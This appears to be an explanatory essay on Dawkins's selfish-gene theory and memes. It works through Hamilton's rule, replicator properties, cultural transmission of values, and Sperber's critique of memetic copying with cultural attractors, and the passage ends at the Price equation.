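# Selfish genes, memes and the persistence of values

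## What is a selfish gene, and what is a replicator?

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the British zoologist Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection makes most sense when biologists follow genes rather than the animals and plants that carry them. A gene can persist as copies for thousands of generations, far longer than any body lasts. Dawkins called anything that gets copied a *replicator*, provided the copies inherit its structure. Towards the end of the book he proposed that human culture also has replicators, which he named memes. Scholars have argued ever since about whether that proposal, or later theories of cultural evolution, can explain why some values last for centuries and others vanish. Much of the argument borrows terms from biology, where they have fairly exact meanings and can be used in calculations.

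### From natural selection to the gene

Natural selection requires variation, heredity and differential fitness. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in 1970, and according to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000), both Dawkins and his critics accepted them. The darkening of moths in industrial regions is a textbook case. Some moths are dark and some pale, dark moths tend to have dark offspring, and birds find more of the pale ones on sooty bark. Suppose that one moth in ten is dark, that offspring always match their parents, and that dark moths leave twice as many surviving offspring as pale ones. The dark share then rises from 10 per cent to about 18, 31 and 47 per cent over three generations. Darwin compared the process to the breeding of dogs and livestock, as The Freethinker (2026) recounts in an anniversary essay, but natural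 selection, unlike a breeder, has no goal.

The recipe doesn't specify what persists. A gene variant, or *allele* (one of the alternative forms that can occupy the same place on a chromosome), can persist. It sits in many bodies at once, and its share of the population can rise or fall over any number of generations. An organism, as Dawkins wrote in *The Selfish Gene Revisited* (2017), has a frequency of one. The moth soon dies, and its full set of genes doesn't persist either, because sexual reproduction passes only half of each parent's genes to each offspring and so breaks up the combination.

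When an animal makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes swap segments, and a long stretch of DNA is more likely to break than a short one. Dawkins therefore defined a gene as any portion of a chromosome that potentially lasts for enough generations to serve as a unit of natural selection. He was following the American biologist George C. Williams, whose 1966 definition is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). Williams defined an evolutionary gene as any hereditary information on which selection acts with a force "several or many times its rate of endogenous change". A variant that mutates faster than selection can raise its numbers does not count. This definition doesn't mention DNA, so people could later try applying it to things other than genes.

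### Hamilton's rule

Dawkins's other great debt was to W. D. Hamilton, who in the 1960s worked on how selection could produce an animal like the worker bee, which dies after stinging an intruder. Hamilton's answer was that relatives share genes, so a gene can spread through the relatives that its carrier helps. His 1963 paper, quoted on Kris Yotam's wiki under *The Selfish Gene*, says the test is not whether the behaviour benefits the animal that performs it but "whether it is to the benefit of the gene G".

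The rule that bears his name states that a gene for helping spreads when

$$rb > c.$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of the same gene inherited from a shared ancestor. Relatedness is one half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for first cousins.

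Take a species in which siblings come in pairs and each normally raises four offspring. A new and rare gene causes the elder of the two, if she carries it, to raise one fewer and to spend the effort on her younger sibling's brood, which gains three. So *c* is 1, *b* is 3, *r* is one half, and *rb* comes to 1.5, which is more than 1. To see why the gene spreads, count the offspring. Because the gene is rare, a family that has it will nearly always have a single copy in one parent, and each child then has an even chance of getting it. Four kinds of pair turn up equally often:

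| Elder sibling | Younger sibling | Elder's offspring | Younger's offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| carries the gene | carries the gene | 3 | 7 |
| carries the gene | lacks it | 3 | 7 |
| lacks it | carries the gene | 4 | 4 |
| lacks it | lacks it | 4 | 4 |

Each helper in the table raises three offspring instead of the four she could have raised. But carriers taken together, elder and younger, average (3 + 7 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 4.25 offspring, against 4 in the population at large, so the gene's share grows. Siblings without the gene in these families do even better than the carriers, averaging 4.75, because some of them receive help and none of them give it. The gene still spreads because these siblings are a tiny fraction of all the animals that lack it.

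If the same help goes to a half-sibling, *rb* is only 0.75 and the gene declines. If helping means one fewer offspring for the helper, the recipient must gain more than two for the gene to spread when the recipient is a full sibling, more than four when it is a half-sibling and more than eight when it is a cousin. An inherited habit of feeding whoever shares the nest is enough to satisfy the rule, so long as nestmates are usually siblings. Animals therefore don't need to be able to work out how closely related they are to others, although Science in School's *The Selfish Gene and Richard Dawkins* infers that they should. Humans may have something closer to this ability, since Debra Lieberman and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2007 that people have a kin-detection system that affects how they treat others.

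Robert Trivers, an American biologist who died in March 2026, used the same fractions to predict conflict between parents and their children. A parent is equally related to all its children, as Persuasion's essay on his work, *Evolution Explains the Human Condition*, explains, but each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Under the rule, genes acting in the parent spread by making one child help another whenever *b* exceeds *c*, but genes acting in the child spread by making it help only when *b* exceeds twice *c*. When *b* is between *c* and twice *c*, selection therefore favours parents that make the child help and children that don't help.

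Hamilton also stated his result in terms of the individual animal. An individual's *inclusive fitness* is its own reproduction, excluding the effects of help or harm from others, plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, each weighted by relatedness. Dawkins quotes the full definition largely to show how hard it is to read, in a chapter that the Vietnamese outlet Znews excerpted as *Tiến hóa từ góc nhìn của gene* ("Evolution from the gene's point of view"). He thinks counting copies of the gene is the simpler way to express the same idea.

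### What "selfish" means

Nothing in the table above requires a gene to want anything. Dawkins calls a gene for helping siblings "selfish" only because copies of it become more common. The journalist Andrew Brown, in *Not selfish — and not really genes* (2026), separates two uses of the word in Dawkins's book. In one, a gene is selfish because it spreads at the expense of some of its carriers, like the bee that dies. In the other, a gene is selfish if it has a distinct identity on which selection can act. Brown writes that this second use implies nothing about psychology, motivation or even behaviour. He adds that a new word for it would have prevented much confusion, "not all of it other people's".

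Selfish genes can also produce cooperative bodies. Every gene shares its body with thousands of others and meets a new set of them each generation, so the variants that spread are those that work well with the genes they are likely to meet. Dawkins calls a sexually breeding population a cartel of mutually compatible genes. He told Prospect, in *Dawkins's leap of faith*, that he had considered the titles *The Immortal Gene* and *The Cooperative Gene*, but his editor held out for *The Selfish Gene*, which sounded provocative. Asked whether he regrets it, he said, "I don't wholly regret it. I sometimes do." Chemistry World's *Why Richard Dawkins' The selfish gene is only part of the story* takes the alternative title as a sign that "selfish" reflects a choice about how to tell the story, but not that the book is wrong.

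### Replicators, vehicles and interactors

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A *vehicle* is the entity whose interactions with the world determine how many copies its replicators leave. A gene for dark wings is a replicator, and the moth is its vehicle. Dawkins came to think less of the vehicle concept over time, and in 1994 he said he had coined the term to bury it.

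The philosopher David Hull offered a different pair of terms, replicator and *interactor*. His replicator passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications. His interactor, in the definition that Godfrey-Smith quotes, interacts with its surroundings "as a cohesive whole" in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. The word "vehicle" suggests a machine with a driver inside it, while "interactor" describes a role that many kinds of thing can fill. The first copying molecules on Earth, which existed before cells, were both replicators and interactors, because they interacted with their surroundings without a body around them.

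Hull's distinction cleared up a dispute. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had objected in 1977 that selection acts directly only on whole organisms, not on single genes. In Hull's terms, Gould was talking about interactors and Dawkins about replicators, and each had a point about his own subject. They still disagreed about causes. Gould came to describe genes as bookkeeping, only a record of what selection has done to organisms. Dawkins replies in Znews' *Vai trò của gene trong tiến hóa* ("The role of genes in evolution") that a gene helps to cause what happens in the next generation, whereas an entry in a ledger does not cause the next transaction. That seems right, but it does not settle how much of the causation one can credit to a single gene, whose effects vary with its surroundings and the other genes present. Godfrey-Smith reports that philosophers argued for years over whether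 it is legitimate to average out that variation, and never agreed.

A second complaint is that the word "replicator" suggests something that copies itself, which genes do not do. Lewontin pointed out that proteins make genes, using existing genes as models. Defenders can accept this without giving up much, since a page in a photocopier does not copy itself either. But accepting it leaves a very loose definition of a replicator. Godfrey-Smith observes that, on the loosest reading, human thumbs are replicators because each generation has thumbs, they resemble the last generation's, and a causal process links them.

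Thumbs are not replicators because a replicator's copies must inherit its structure, including any changes to it. A child does not inherit a scar on a parent's thumb, but when a gene in an egg or sperm cell is altered, its copies carry the alteration. Dawkins used the same test to exclude whole organisms, even those that reproduce asexually and pass on their entire genome, because an organism cannot pass on changes in its own structure. Genes clearly pass this test, but it is much less clear whether ideas do.

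### Longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity

According to Dawkins, successful replicators have three properties. *Longevity* is how long a replicator lasts. In the 1976 book this included the durability of a single copy, though what counts in evolution is the survival of the type through its line of copies. *Fecundity* is how many copies a replicator produces. *Copying fidelity* is how closely its copies resemble it.

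A toy calculation shows how they trade off. Suppose that in each period a share *s* of the existing copies survives, that each existing copy gives rise to *f* new ones, and that a fraction *q* of the new ones are accurate. The number of true copies then multiplies in each period by

$$s + fq.$$

With *s* at 0.5, *f* at 1 and *q* at 0.4, the multiplier is 0.9 and the replicator declines. Raising the accuracy, *q*, to 0.6 increases the multiplier to 1.1, so the replicator spreads. Keeping *q* at 0.4 but raising the number of new copies, *f*, to 1.5 also gives 1.1. Genes are an extreme case because each physical molecule is short-lived, but the copying is so accurate that the sequence can long outlast the molecules that carry it. Where two variants compete for the same limited space, the one with the higher multiplier takes over, even if both could have grown alone.

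A carrier's welfare affects that sum only by changing how many copies survive and how many new ones appear. For most genes it matters a great deal, because a moth must survive to lay eggs, and this is why organisms are on the whole well built. But some genes spread without helping their carriers. Why Evolution Is True's *David Dobbs mucks up evolution, part I* (2013) gives the example of meiotic drive. An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half its eggs or sperm, but a driving gene destroys the other copy in the gonads and so ends up in more than half of the offspring.

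A gene can also persist despite killing its carriers if it acts late enough in life. A gene that causes fatal cancer at the age of ten disappears with the child, but one that does so at sixty has already had its chance to pass into the next generation. In New Humanist's *Richard Dawkins on our immortal genes*, Dawkins describes ageing humans as a dustbin for such late-acting lethal genes. Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence that something benefits its carriers, since it may have lasted because copies of it kept appearing.

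### The book at fifty

Oxford University Press's anniversary edition of *The Selfish Gene* (2026) came out in June and drew some unenthusiastic reassessments. In *Nature*, the historian of science Nathaniel Comfort called for an update. He finds the gene's-eye view deterministic, because it implies that traits such as aggression are hard-wired, and he objected that Dawkins's organisms are passive. Comfort's *Richard Dawkins's book of the dead is haunted by ghosts* (2024) made a similar complaint, that Dawkins gives genes agency and treats the organism as a "mere vehicle". In *Scientific American*, the science writer Philip Ball noted that developmental biologists use "gene" to mean a resource that cells use, while evolutionary biologists treat the gene as a small strategist. He asked what the metaphor explains if "cooperative" would serve as well as "selfish". Science and Culture Today, a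 site hostile to Darwinism, quotes both men at length as a sign that the theory is in trouble, but the passages it quotes criticise a way of describing evolution and do not deny that natural selection occurs.

Others have judged the book more kindly. In his lecture *The Selfish Gene at 50* (2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha argued that many of Dawkins's insights are correct in important ways, despite fifty years of new biology. *Nature* itself had published a warm retrospective a decade earlier, Ridley's *Richard Dawkins's bold book has stood the test of time*.

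Dawkins's defence rests mostly on definitions. He told Prospect that genomics is fascinating but "it has nothing to do with it". In the new epilogue, which Brown quotes, he distinguishes the study of what genes are from the study of how inherited traits pass down the generations, and says he is concerned only with the second. This answers part of Ball's complaint. If a gene is whatever heritable difference we can count from one generation to the next, then disputes about its molecular boundaries don't undermine the argument. The defence is less help against Comfort. A definition chosen so that new findings about DNA cannot affect it also doesn't show how strongly any human trait depends on genes, which is what readers who took the book to say that aggression is hard-wired wanted to know.

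Godfrey-Smith gave a better explanation of the problem in 2000. Dawkins described organisms as robots programmed by their genes, and Godfrey-Smith traces this to the idea that genes are the true beneficiaries of evolution and that bodies exist for their sake. There is no fact about who ultimately benefits beyond the facts about which entities survived and multiplied and what helped them do so. On that reading, one can accept all of Hamilton's arithmetic without describing organisms as robots.

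### Values, practices and who learns from whom

People inherit values and practices as well as genes. Here, a *value* is a lasting disposition to treat something as worth pursuing, protecting or avoiding, and a *practice* is a recurrent way of behaving that people learn from others. Thrift, for example, is a value, and keeping a household account book is a practice. The two often occur together, but a family can keep filling in the book after it stops caring about thrift, or care about thrift without keeping accounts.

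Animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, but people can also learn values and practices from others. Students of culture call learning from one's parents *vertical transmission*. *Horizontal transmission*, in the broad sense, is learning from peers or anyone else who is not a parent, and it can allow a value to last even if its holders have fewer children. For example, the holders of a rare value might raise only 0.8 children for every one their neighbours raise, in a population of constant size. If all those children adopt the value and nobody else does, it becomes a fifth less common each generation, just as a gene with the same effect would. If holders also win over an average of 0.3 of their neighbours' children each, every holder is replaced by 1.1 new ones, so the value spreads even though its holders still have smaller families.

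## What is a meme, and why might a value spread without helping those who hold it?

Dawkins introduced the idea of memes because he was dissatisfied with how his fellow Darwinians explained culture. They looked for biological advantages, suggesting for example that tribal religion might have helped people survive by holding hunting bands together. Dawkins found such ideas plausible but thought they could not account for the huge differences between human cultures. Chapter 11 of *The Selfish Gene* offers another possibility, that a cultural trait may have evolved as it has "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

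### A second replicator

Richard Dawkins wanted a noun for a unit of imitation, so he took *mimeme* from a Greek root and shortened it to *meme* to sound like "gene". His examples are tunes, ideas, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots or building arches. The captioned pictures that people now call memes would count, and so would the habit of saying grace. Values also count, provided people pick them up from one another rather than each working them out alone.

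Birds can also pass on songs by imitation. On an island off New Zealand, P. F. Jenkins counted about nine songs among the saddlebacks and found that young males learned theirs from neighbours rather than inheriting them from their fathers. Now and then a male got a song wrong, and younger birds copied the new version. There is a separate dispute about whether people copy ideas as accurately.

Dawkins gives perhaps his clearest human example in the notes to the 1989 edition. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but nearly everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the hiss of the "s" and the hard "k" carry across a noisy room, so a child who doesn't know the words hears the wrong version more clearly and picks it up. Nobody gains by singing the extra words or has to prefer them. Unlike most of his examples, this one can be tested. He proposes that a few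 people start singing "God saves our gracious Queen" and see whether it catches on.

A gene competes with its alleles for the same place on a chromosome. Memes have no such places, but Dawkins argued that they still compete, because a brain can attend to only one or a few things at once. Broadcasting time, newspaper columns and library shelves are also limited. "Compete" is shorthand, as "selfish" was for genes, and means that people who take up one idea have less time for others. In *The meme's eye view*, the British psychologist Susan Blackmore adds that people meet far more ideas than they can remember, let alone pass on.

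Some memes do better when they occur together. Dawkins compares them to the genes of a carnivore, where sharp teeth are most useful if the gut can digest meat. An organised church, with its buildings, rituals, laws, music and writings, might be a set of memes that support one another. Later writers call such a set a *memeplex*. Dawkins conjectured that an established set is hard for new memes to invade. If so, how long a value lasts depends partly on its holders' other beliefs. For example, a rule of fasting makes little sense to someone who doesn't believe in the god who commands it.

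### God, hell, faith and celibacy

Dawkins argues that belief in a god spreads because it appeals to people. It gives a superficially plausible answer to hard questions about existence, offers hope that the next world will put right the injustices of this one, and comforts people as a placebo does. Colleagues objected that this begged the question, since "appeal" means appeal to brains, and natural selection of genes shaped brains. He replied that once genes had built brains capable of imitation, whatever people copied could evolve in its own way and need not serve genes. That answers the demand for a genetic advantage, but the explanation is still circular if the only sign that an idea appeals to people is that they copy it. One would have to measure the appeal in some other way, for instance by finding out whether bereaved people become more religious.

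Fear of hell gives believers a strong reason to keep their belief and, if they are parents, to warn their children. Dawkins doubted that priests had been clever enough to plan this, and thought it more likely that the doctrine had lasted because of its psychological impact. The doctrine resembles the "viral sentences" that readers sent to Douglas Hofstadter for his column in *Scientific American*, which Blackmore describes in *The Power of the Meme Meme*. The simplest is "Copy me!", and stronger versions add a curse for those who refuse or three wishes for those who comply. A curse frightens only people who believe in the power behind it. The ideas of hell and God go together so well because belief in God makes the threat credible, and the threat discourages people from giving up that belief.

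Dawkins defines faith as blind trust without evidence or even against it. It counts as a value here because its holders think such trust is worth cultivating. He says Christians tell the story of Doubting Thomas, the apostle who asked for evidence, so that listeners will admire the other apostles, who needed none. People who think doubt is shameful don't look for reasons to stop believing, which protects their other doctrines as well as faith itself. In the earlier calculation, faith mainly raises the share of existing copies that survive. Many believers would reject Dawkins's definition, since they think they have good reasons for what they believe. The mechanism applies only to the extent that a community discourages questions.

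Celibacy is a striking case because a gene for it would nearly always die out. Dawkins asks readers to suppose that marriage takes up time and attention that a priest would otherwise spend influencing his flock. An unmarried priest would then persuade more boys to follow him than a married one would, and celibacy would spread by teaching and example even though no priest passed it to a child. Dawkins offers this only for the sake of argument, and gives no figures for how many recruits married and unmarried clergy attract. The priesthood can also remain celibate for centuries only if lay families keep having sons who can join it.

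### How much can a value cost its holders?

Dawkins (1991), in *Viruses of the Mind*, compared the routes by which beliefs travel with diseases. A religion that passes from parents to children follows the pattern of Huntington's disease, which is hereditary, while one that a preacher brings to strangers spreads like measles. The route limits what a value can cost, and the earlier sum for a value whose holders have smaller families (0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1) is one case of a general rule. Let *w* be the number of children that holders raise for every one that other people raise, *v* the share of those children who adopt the value, and *h* the average number of people from other families whom each holder wins over. In a population of constant size, a rare value then spreads if

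$$wv + h > 1.$$

With vertical transmission alone, *h* is zero, so the value spreads only if its holders have more children than their neighbours. In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore (2024) gives the example of religions that tell followers to have many children and raise them in the faith. But if each holder converts 1.1 outsiders, the value can spread even when *w* is zero.

The Shakers came close to that extreme. They were a Protestant sect whose leader, Ann Lee, brought a few followers from England to America in 1774. All members were celibate, so the sect could grow only by converting adults and taking in children from outside, who could leave when they grew up. It had several thousand members by the middle of the nineteenth century. Converts then became scarcer, and by the 2020s only two or three Shakers remained, in a single community in Maine.

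Suppose a celibate group has 4,000 members, and each year 3 per cent die and another 4 per cent leave. It needs 280 recruits a year to maintain its size. Each recruit must be born to parents who were not celibate, so the more of the population the group converts, the fewer parents remain to supply recruits. The rise of the Shakers shows that a practice can spread even when everyone who follows it stops having children. It does not show that celibacy attracted anyone, since converts may have come for the worship or the security of communal life and accepted celibacy as a condition of joining.

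A value can lead some of its holders to their deaths and still persist, as long as enough people who share it remain to pass it on. Too few followers of the American preacher Jim Jones remained after more than 900 people died at Jonestown, Guyana, in 1978, and the sect came to an end. Dawkins makes the same point about computer viruses, since one that instantly wrecks every machine it reaches will not spread to many.

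The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* discusses a less extreme example. In nineteenth-century Italy, the average number of children per woman fell from about five to about two. In 1981 the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman argued that a preference for small families could not have spread like this if women had learned it only from their mothers. Suppose that one woman in ten has two children and the rest have five, that all the children survive, and that every daughter copies her mother. The small-family share then falls from 10 per cent to about 4.3, 1.7 and 0.7 per cent over three generations. A small-family woman has one daughter on average, while her neighbours have two and a half. To keep the preference's share level while it is rare, she must therefore pass it to about one and a half of her neighbours' daughters as well as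 her own.

In Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's model, small families could replace large ones only if women were inclined to adopt the new preference even when few of the people they knew held it, rather than simply adopting the most common preference around them. The model does not explain this inclination, and it assumes that women were copying one another. If couples had fewer children because more of them survived, or because schooling had become expensive, birth rates could have fallen with hardly any imitation.

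Learning from non-parents can leave people with far fewer descendants, but Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the modern study of cultural evolution, argue that natural selection allowed it because it is beneficial on average. People who copy a successful neighbour acquire useful techniques that they would struggle to discover for themselves, and this benefit outweighs the harm from the occasional bad technique.

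### Who benefits?

Italian women who had two children instead of five left fewer descendants, but their own lives may well have been easier. A value can therefore be bad for its holders' genes but good for the holders. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett urged people to ask *cui bono?*, or "who benefits?", and to count the replicator itself among the possible answers. In a passage that Dawkins quoted at the start of *Viruses of the Mind*, Dennett wrote that memes give people an incalculable store of advantages, "with some Trojan horses thrown in".

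A value benefits itself only in the sense that it leaves more copies. Godfrey-Smith similarly argued that there is no deeper fact about who benefits from evolution. Asking who benefits is still useful, because it prompts historians to check other possible beneficiaries. Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry checked them for the European witch persecutions, in which courts executed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people. As Blackmore reports, they found that the persecutors in the German city of Trier did not profit, that the trials were slow and expensive, and that contemporaries described misery on all sides. They concluded that beliefs about pacts with the Devil and flights to sabbats had persisted without substantially benefiting anyone. Ruling out other beneficiaries doesn't show how the beliefs spread, so Hofhuis and Boudry also asked which versions survived and why. For instance, a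 court that believes in sabbats has a reason to make the accused name others who attended.

Blackmore goes much further and proposes that memes drove the evolution of the human brain, which is about three times as large as expected for an ape of our size. In her account, once our ancestors could imitate, good imitators picked up useful skills, so genes for imitating well spread. Other people then benefited from copying the best imitators, and they copied the dances and head-dresses along with the tools. Skill at the popular dances brought status and perhaps mates, so selection favoured brains that could copy whatever was popular, useful or not. Blackmore thinks this is why people enjoy music and religious ritual.

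Blackmore cites a computer model by P. G. Higgs in which memes could either help or harm their carriers. The ability to imitate rose slowly and then very quickly, and memes spread like an epidemic. But average fitness also rose, which we would also expect if brains grew simply because culture was useful to genes. In *What's the matter with memes?*, an essay on why memetics produced so little research, the anthropologist Robert Aunger objects that Blackmore uses memes to explain nearly everything interesting about human evolution, and argues that if memes explain everything, they explain nothing.

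Dawkins later claimed much less. In the 1989 notes he described his designs on human culture as "modest almost to vanishing point", and wrote that he had wanted to "cut the gene down to size" by showing that DNA need not be the only replicator. He repeated this in Time's *The Selfish Meme* (1999), though he welcomed the more ambitious theories of Dennett and Blackmore. He told the interviewer Tom Ireland, in *Life, The Universe & Everything*, that he had never really thought of memes as a way to understand culture. His 1976 chapter is more ambitious. It begins from what he calls the "formidable challenge of explaining culture" and spends several pages on why religions last.

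### Viruses of the mind

The Skeptic's *Notions of belief* (2026) recounts that Dawkins also delivered *Viruses of the Mind* as a lecture in London in November 1992. He argues that a virus needs surroundings that copy information accurately and obey the instructions in it. Cells do this for DNA, and computers for programs. Brains are less reliable, but he thinks they are good enough, since children pick up local accents so closely that a New Yorker can tell the Bronx from Brooklyn. Most children also follow their parents' religion. He then lists the symptoms of infection in the style of a medical textbook. The patient has a conviction that isn't based on evidence, is proud of that, prefers mysteries to remain unsolved, and may be hostile to people of rival faiths.

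Dawkins denies that science is a virus, arguing that scientists test ideas before they pass them on, whereas a person's religion depends mostly on where they were born. Percival, in *Dawkins and Incurable Mind Viruses?*, replies that the supposed symptoms of a mind virus either protect a belief only weakly against criticism or are virtues, and that Dawkins's own demand for justification could equally be called a mind virus. The complaint that people use the term only for beliefs they dislike has some merit. Upbringing also explains why most people accept that the Earth goes round the Sun, which few of them have checked. Dawkins can answer that astronomers did check, and that the rest of us learned it from them indirectly. That answer works less well for values, because most people who think slavery is wrong also learned this from those around them, and no observation could have settled the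 question.

Defenders of memes reply that the theory doesn't imply that memes are harmful. The brain scientist Juan Delius placed them on a spectrum from malignant parasites to benign partners, an approach Dawkins welcomed in 1989. Blackmore likewise holds that memes can be helpful, neutral or harmful, and that helping people is one of several ways a meme can get copied. On this view, anyone who calls a value a virus is claiming that it does harm, as well as saying something about how it spreads. The claim about harm needs its own evidence, of the kind Hofhuis and Boudry looked for in Trier.

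### Who could rebel?

Dawkins ends his chapter on memes by claiming that "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." His reason is that people have foresight, and he illustrates this with animals that either fight, as hawks, or give way, as doves. They would all do better if all were doves, but a single hawk among doves wins every contest, so an all-dove population doesn't last. Selection leads instead to an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, one that rare alternatives cannot displace once nearly everyone follows it. People can foresee that they would all gain from peace, and can work out together how to keep it.

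Lewontin, with the neuroscientist Steven Rose and the psychologist Leon Kamin, accused Dawkins of invoking a free will that his biology did not allow. Dawkins answered that genes influence behaviour only statistically and that other influences can override them, as happens when people use contraception. This seems right about genes. A brain that evolved to seek sex and affection can find them in ways that leave no offspring. But the answer is harder to extend to memes, because people learn much of what they reason with from others. Blackmore concludes that no independent self is left to rebel, since the self that seems to have beliefs and free will is itself a memeplex.

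Dawkins's theory does not need such a self. Pain and affection, which nobody has to learn, can turn people against what they have been taught, and so can other things they have learned. Dawkins compares scientific reasoning to anti-viral software, and his example of a recovery is the philosopher Anthony Kenny. As a young Catholic priest, Kenny so enjoyed saying Mass that he later compared it to a love affair. In Dawkins's telling, he left the priesthood because he could no longer tolerate the contradictions in Catholic belief. Other people had presumably taught him how to spot a contradiction, just as they had taught him the doctrine, and he could use that skill to examine the doctrine.

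Choosing a value in this way does not make it last. People who agree to live as doves still have to persuade their children and newcomers to do the same, and the agreement has to compete for attention with values that nobody deliberately chose.

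## Are ideas copied, or rebuilt in each mind?

People can pass on a value only as accurately as others learn it. Selection needs fairly accurate copying, and critics of memes have long argued that people copy one another too loosely. Dawkins himself gives an example in his foreword to *La máquina de los memes* (2000), the Spanish edition of Blackmore's *The Meme Machine*. One of his Oxford students used to shut her eyes, drop her head and freeze for half a minute before answering a hard question. When he imitated her, a colleague recognised the habit as Ludwig Wittgenstein's. The student's parents were philosophers who revered Wittgenstein, so Dawkins counted himself the fourth generation to perform the gesture. He had no doubt that it had changed along the way.

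### Copying the boat or copying the folds

Dawkins answers the critics with two versions of Chinese whispers, the game in which children pass a whispered message down a line. He had not tried either version. In the first, an adult shows the first of twenty children a picture of a Chinese junk and asks her to draw it. The second child sees only that drawing and copies it, and so on down the line. Each drawing will look something like the one before, but Dawkins expects the twentieth to look nothing like the original picture. In the second version, someone teaches the first child to fold a junk from a square of paper, and each child teaches the next. Dawkins expects that in a few lines a child will forget a step and everyone after her will make the same botched boat, but that in most lines the twentieth boat will be about as good as the first.

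Blackmore describes the drawing game as copying the product and the folding game as copying the instructions. A child who copies a drawing also copies its mistakes. The first folding instruction is to bring the four corners of the square exactly to the centre. If the fifth child is clumsy, her boat comes out lopsided, but the sixth assumes that the corners were meant to meet and folds them properly. Dawkins describes such instructions as self-correcting. They don't have to be in words, since an English apprentice could learn from a Japanese carpenter without sharing a language. If the carpenter hits his thumb, the apprentice doesn't imitate that, but learns to keep hitting the nail until it is straight and fully in.

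Dawkins thinks the same lesson applies to language and to religious and traditional customs. It could apply to a norm. For example, a child whose father returns a borrowed ladder a week late, and apologises, can still learn that people should return things on time.

### Where does the resemblance come from?

The French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, argued that memeticists offer accurate copying as an explanation when the resemblance between one person's ideas and another's is the very thing that needs explaining. He set three minimal conditions for calling one thing, B, a replica of another, A:

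1. A causes B, given suitable background conditions.
2. B resembles A in the relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B gets from A the information that makes B resemble A.

Genes meet all three, since a change in a gene also appears in its copies.

Contagious laughter meets only the conditions about cause and resemblance. One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014), Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber describe the first laugh as a trigger rather than a model.

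Sperber also changed the drawing game. People are bad at reproducing a random squiggle from memory but very good at reproducing a five-pointed star, because they recognise the star and draw another from what they already know. If one arm of the original were slightly too short, they would probably lengthen it. So a line of twenty people could produce twenty good stars, each caused by the one before but not getting its shape from it.

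This reasoning undermines part of Dawkins's reply. The sixth child's folds are straight because she worked out what the fifth was trying to do, and she can't have got the straightness from a crooked boat. But she probably copied the order of the folds, because no child would hit on a sequence of twenty or thirty alone, and she would have learned a different sequence if her teacher had used one. The paper junk therefore seems partly copied and partly rebuilt.

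Words are only partly copied. Claidière and colleagues accept that a child learning "dog" more or less imitates the sound. But she can't observe the meaning, so she has to infer it, perhaps from an adult who says "what a nice dog!" while they both look at a terrier. Then she has to extend it to all dogs but not to cats. Sperber makes the same point about grammar, which children pick up without anyone teaching them the rules.

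The blog post *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010) defends memes against these examples. It points out that people who can draw a star must have learned it somewhere, so copying did take place, only years earlier. But they probably learned it from many stars, and it would be hard to say which one today's drawing was copied from. The post also argues that a grammatical rule passes Sperber's own test, since a child's rule comes from the rule that other speakers follow. This is partly true, because children in Japan do learn Japanese. But each child hears different sentences, none of which states the rule, so some of the similarity between their grammars must come from the children.

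In *More Memetic Misunderstandings*, the commentator Tim Tyler says that a listener who retells a joke and laughs at the punchline, as the original teller did, has copied the idea of laughing there but not the sound. He also rightly argues that the QWERTY layout must come from earlier keyboards, since teams designing a keyboard from scratch would each arrive at a different layout. Sperber, however, asked memeticists to show that elements of culture "inherit all or nearly all their relevant properties" from the elements they replicate. Tyler calls this a straw man, and it is a demanding standard. But they still disagree about how much of culture is copied in detail, like the keyboard layout, and how much each person rebuilds from a general idea, like the laugh.

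### Stability without accurate copying

Sperber argues that traditions can last even when people rebuild ideas instead of copying them, because learners often change what they receive in the same direction. He calls a form that their changes converge on a *cultural attractor*. Claidière and colleagues imagine a lecturer who misspells a word and a student who spells it correctly in her notes. If everyone copied faithfully, the mistake would become the new model, but students correct it and the usual spelling survives.

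Norms could last in the same way. Suppose that in several fishing villages two partners share each catch, and custom gives the elder partner half. Each generation remembers its elders' custom with a typical error of five percentage points. If people follow their memories, the errors accumulate, and after sixteen generations the villages will typically be about 20 points away from an equal split. But an equal split is easy to remember and hard to dispute. If each generation moves halfway from what it remembers towards an equal split, the villages will typically stay within about three points of it, however many generations pass.

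The correction would also soon make it impossible to tell from a village's custom where it had started. Leaving memory errors aside, a village that began by giving the elder partner 90 per cent would give him 70, 60 and then 55 per cent over the next three generations. Equal sharing would last in these villages without anyone inheriting it as they inherit a gene, and it could change quickly if circumstances made some other division seem obvious.

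Attractors can differ between groups, and *Defining and explaining culture* (Sperber and Claidière, 2008) also counts the surroundings among the forces that shape them. Cooks who take up a foreign stew shift it towards the local cuisine, partly out of habit and partly because of the ingredients they can buy. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes a similar change in a political slogan that Lada Adamic and colleagues traced on social media. Users asked one another to copy and paste the text by hand, and the mutation rate was 11 per cent. The original said that no one should die because they can't afford health insurance. Conservatives kept the moral appeal but rebuilt the rest to fit what they already believed, so their version said that no one should die because the government is involved in health care.

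### The Price equation

A value's average strength in a population can therefore change because some people win more followers than others, or because followers alter what they learn. The American scientist George Price found an equation that separates these two sources of change. He devised it for biology but expected it to apply to other kinds of selection as well. It states that

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + E(w\,\Delta z).$$

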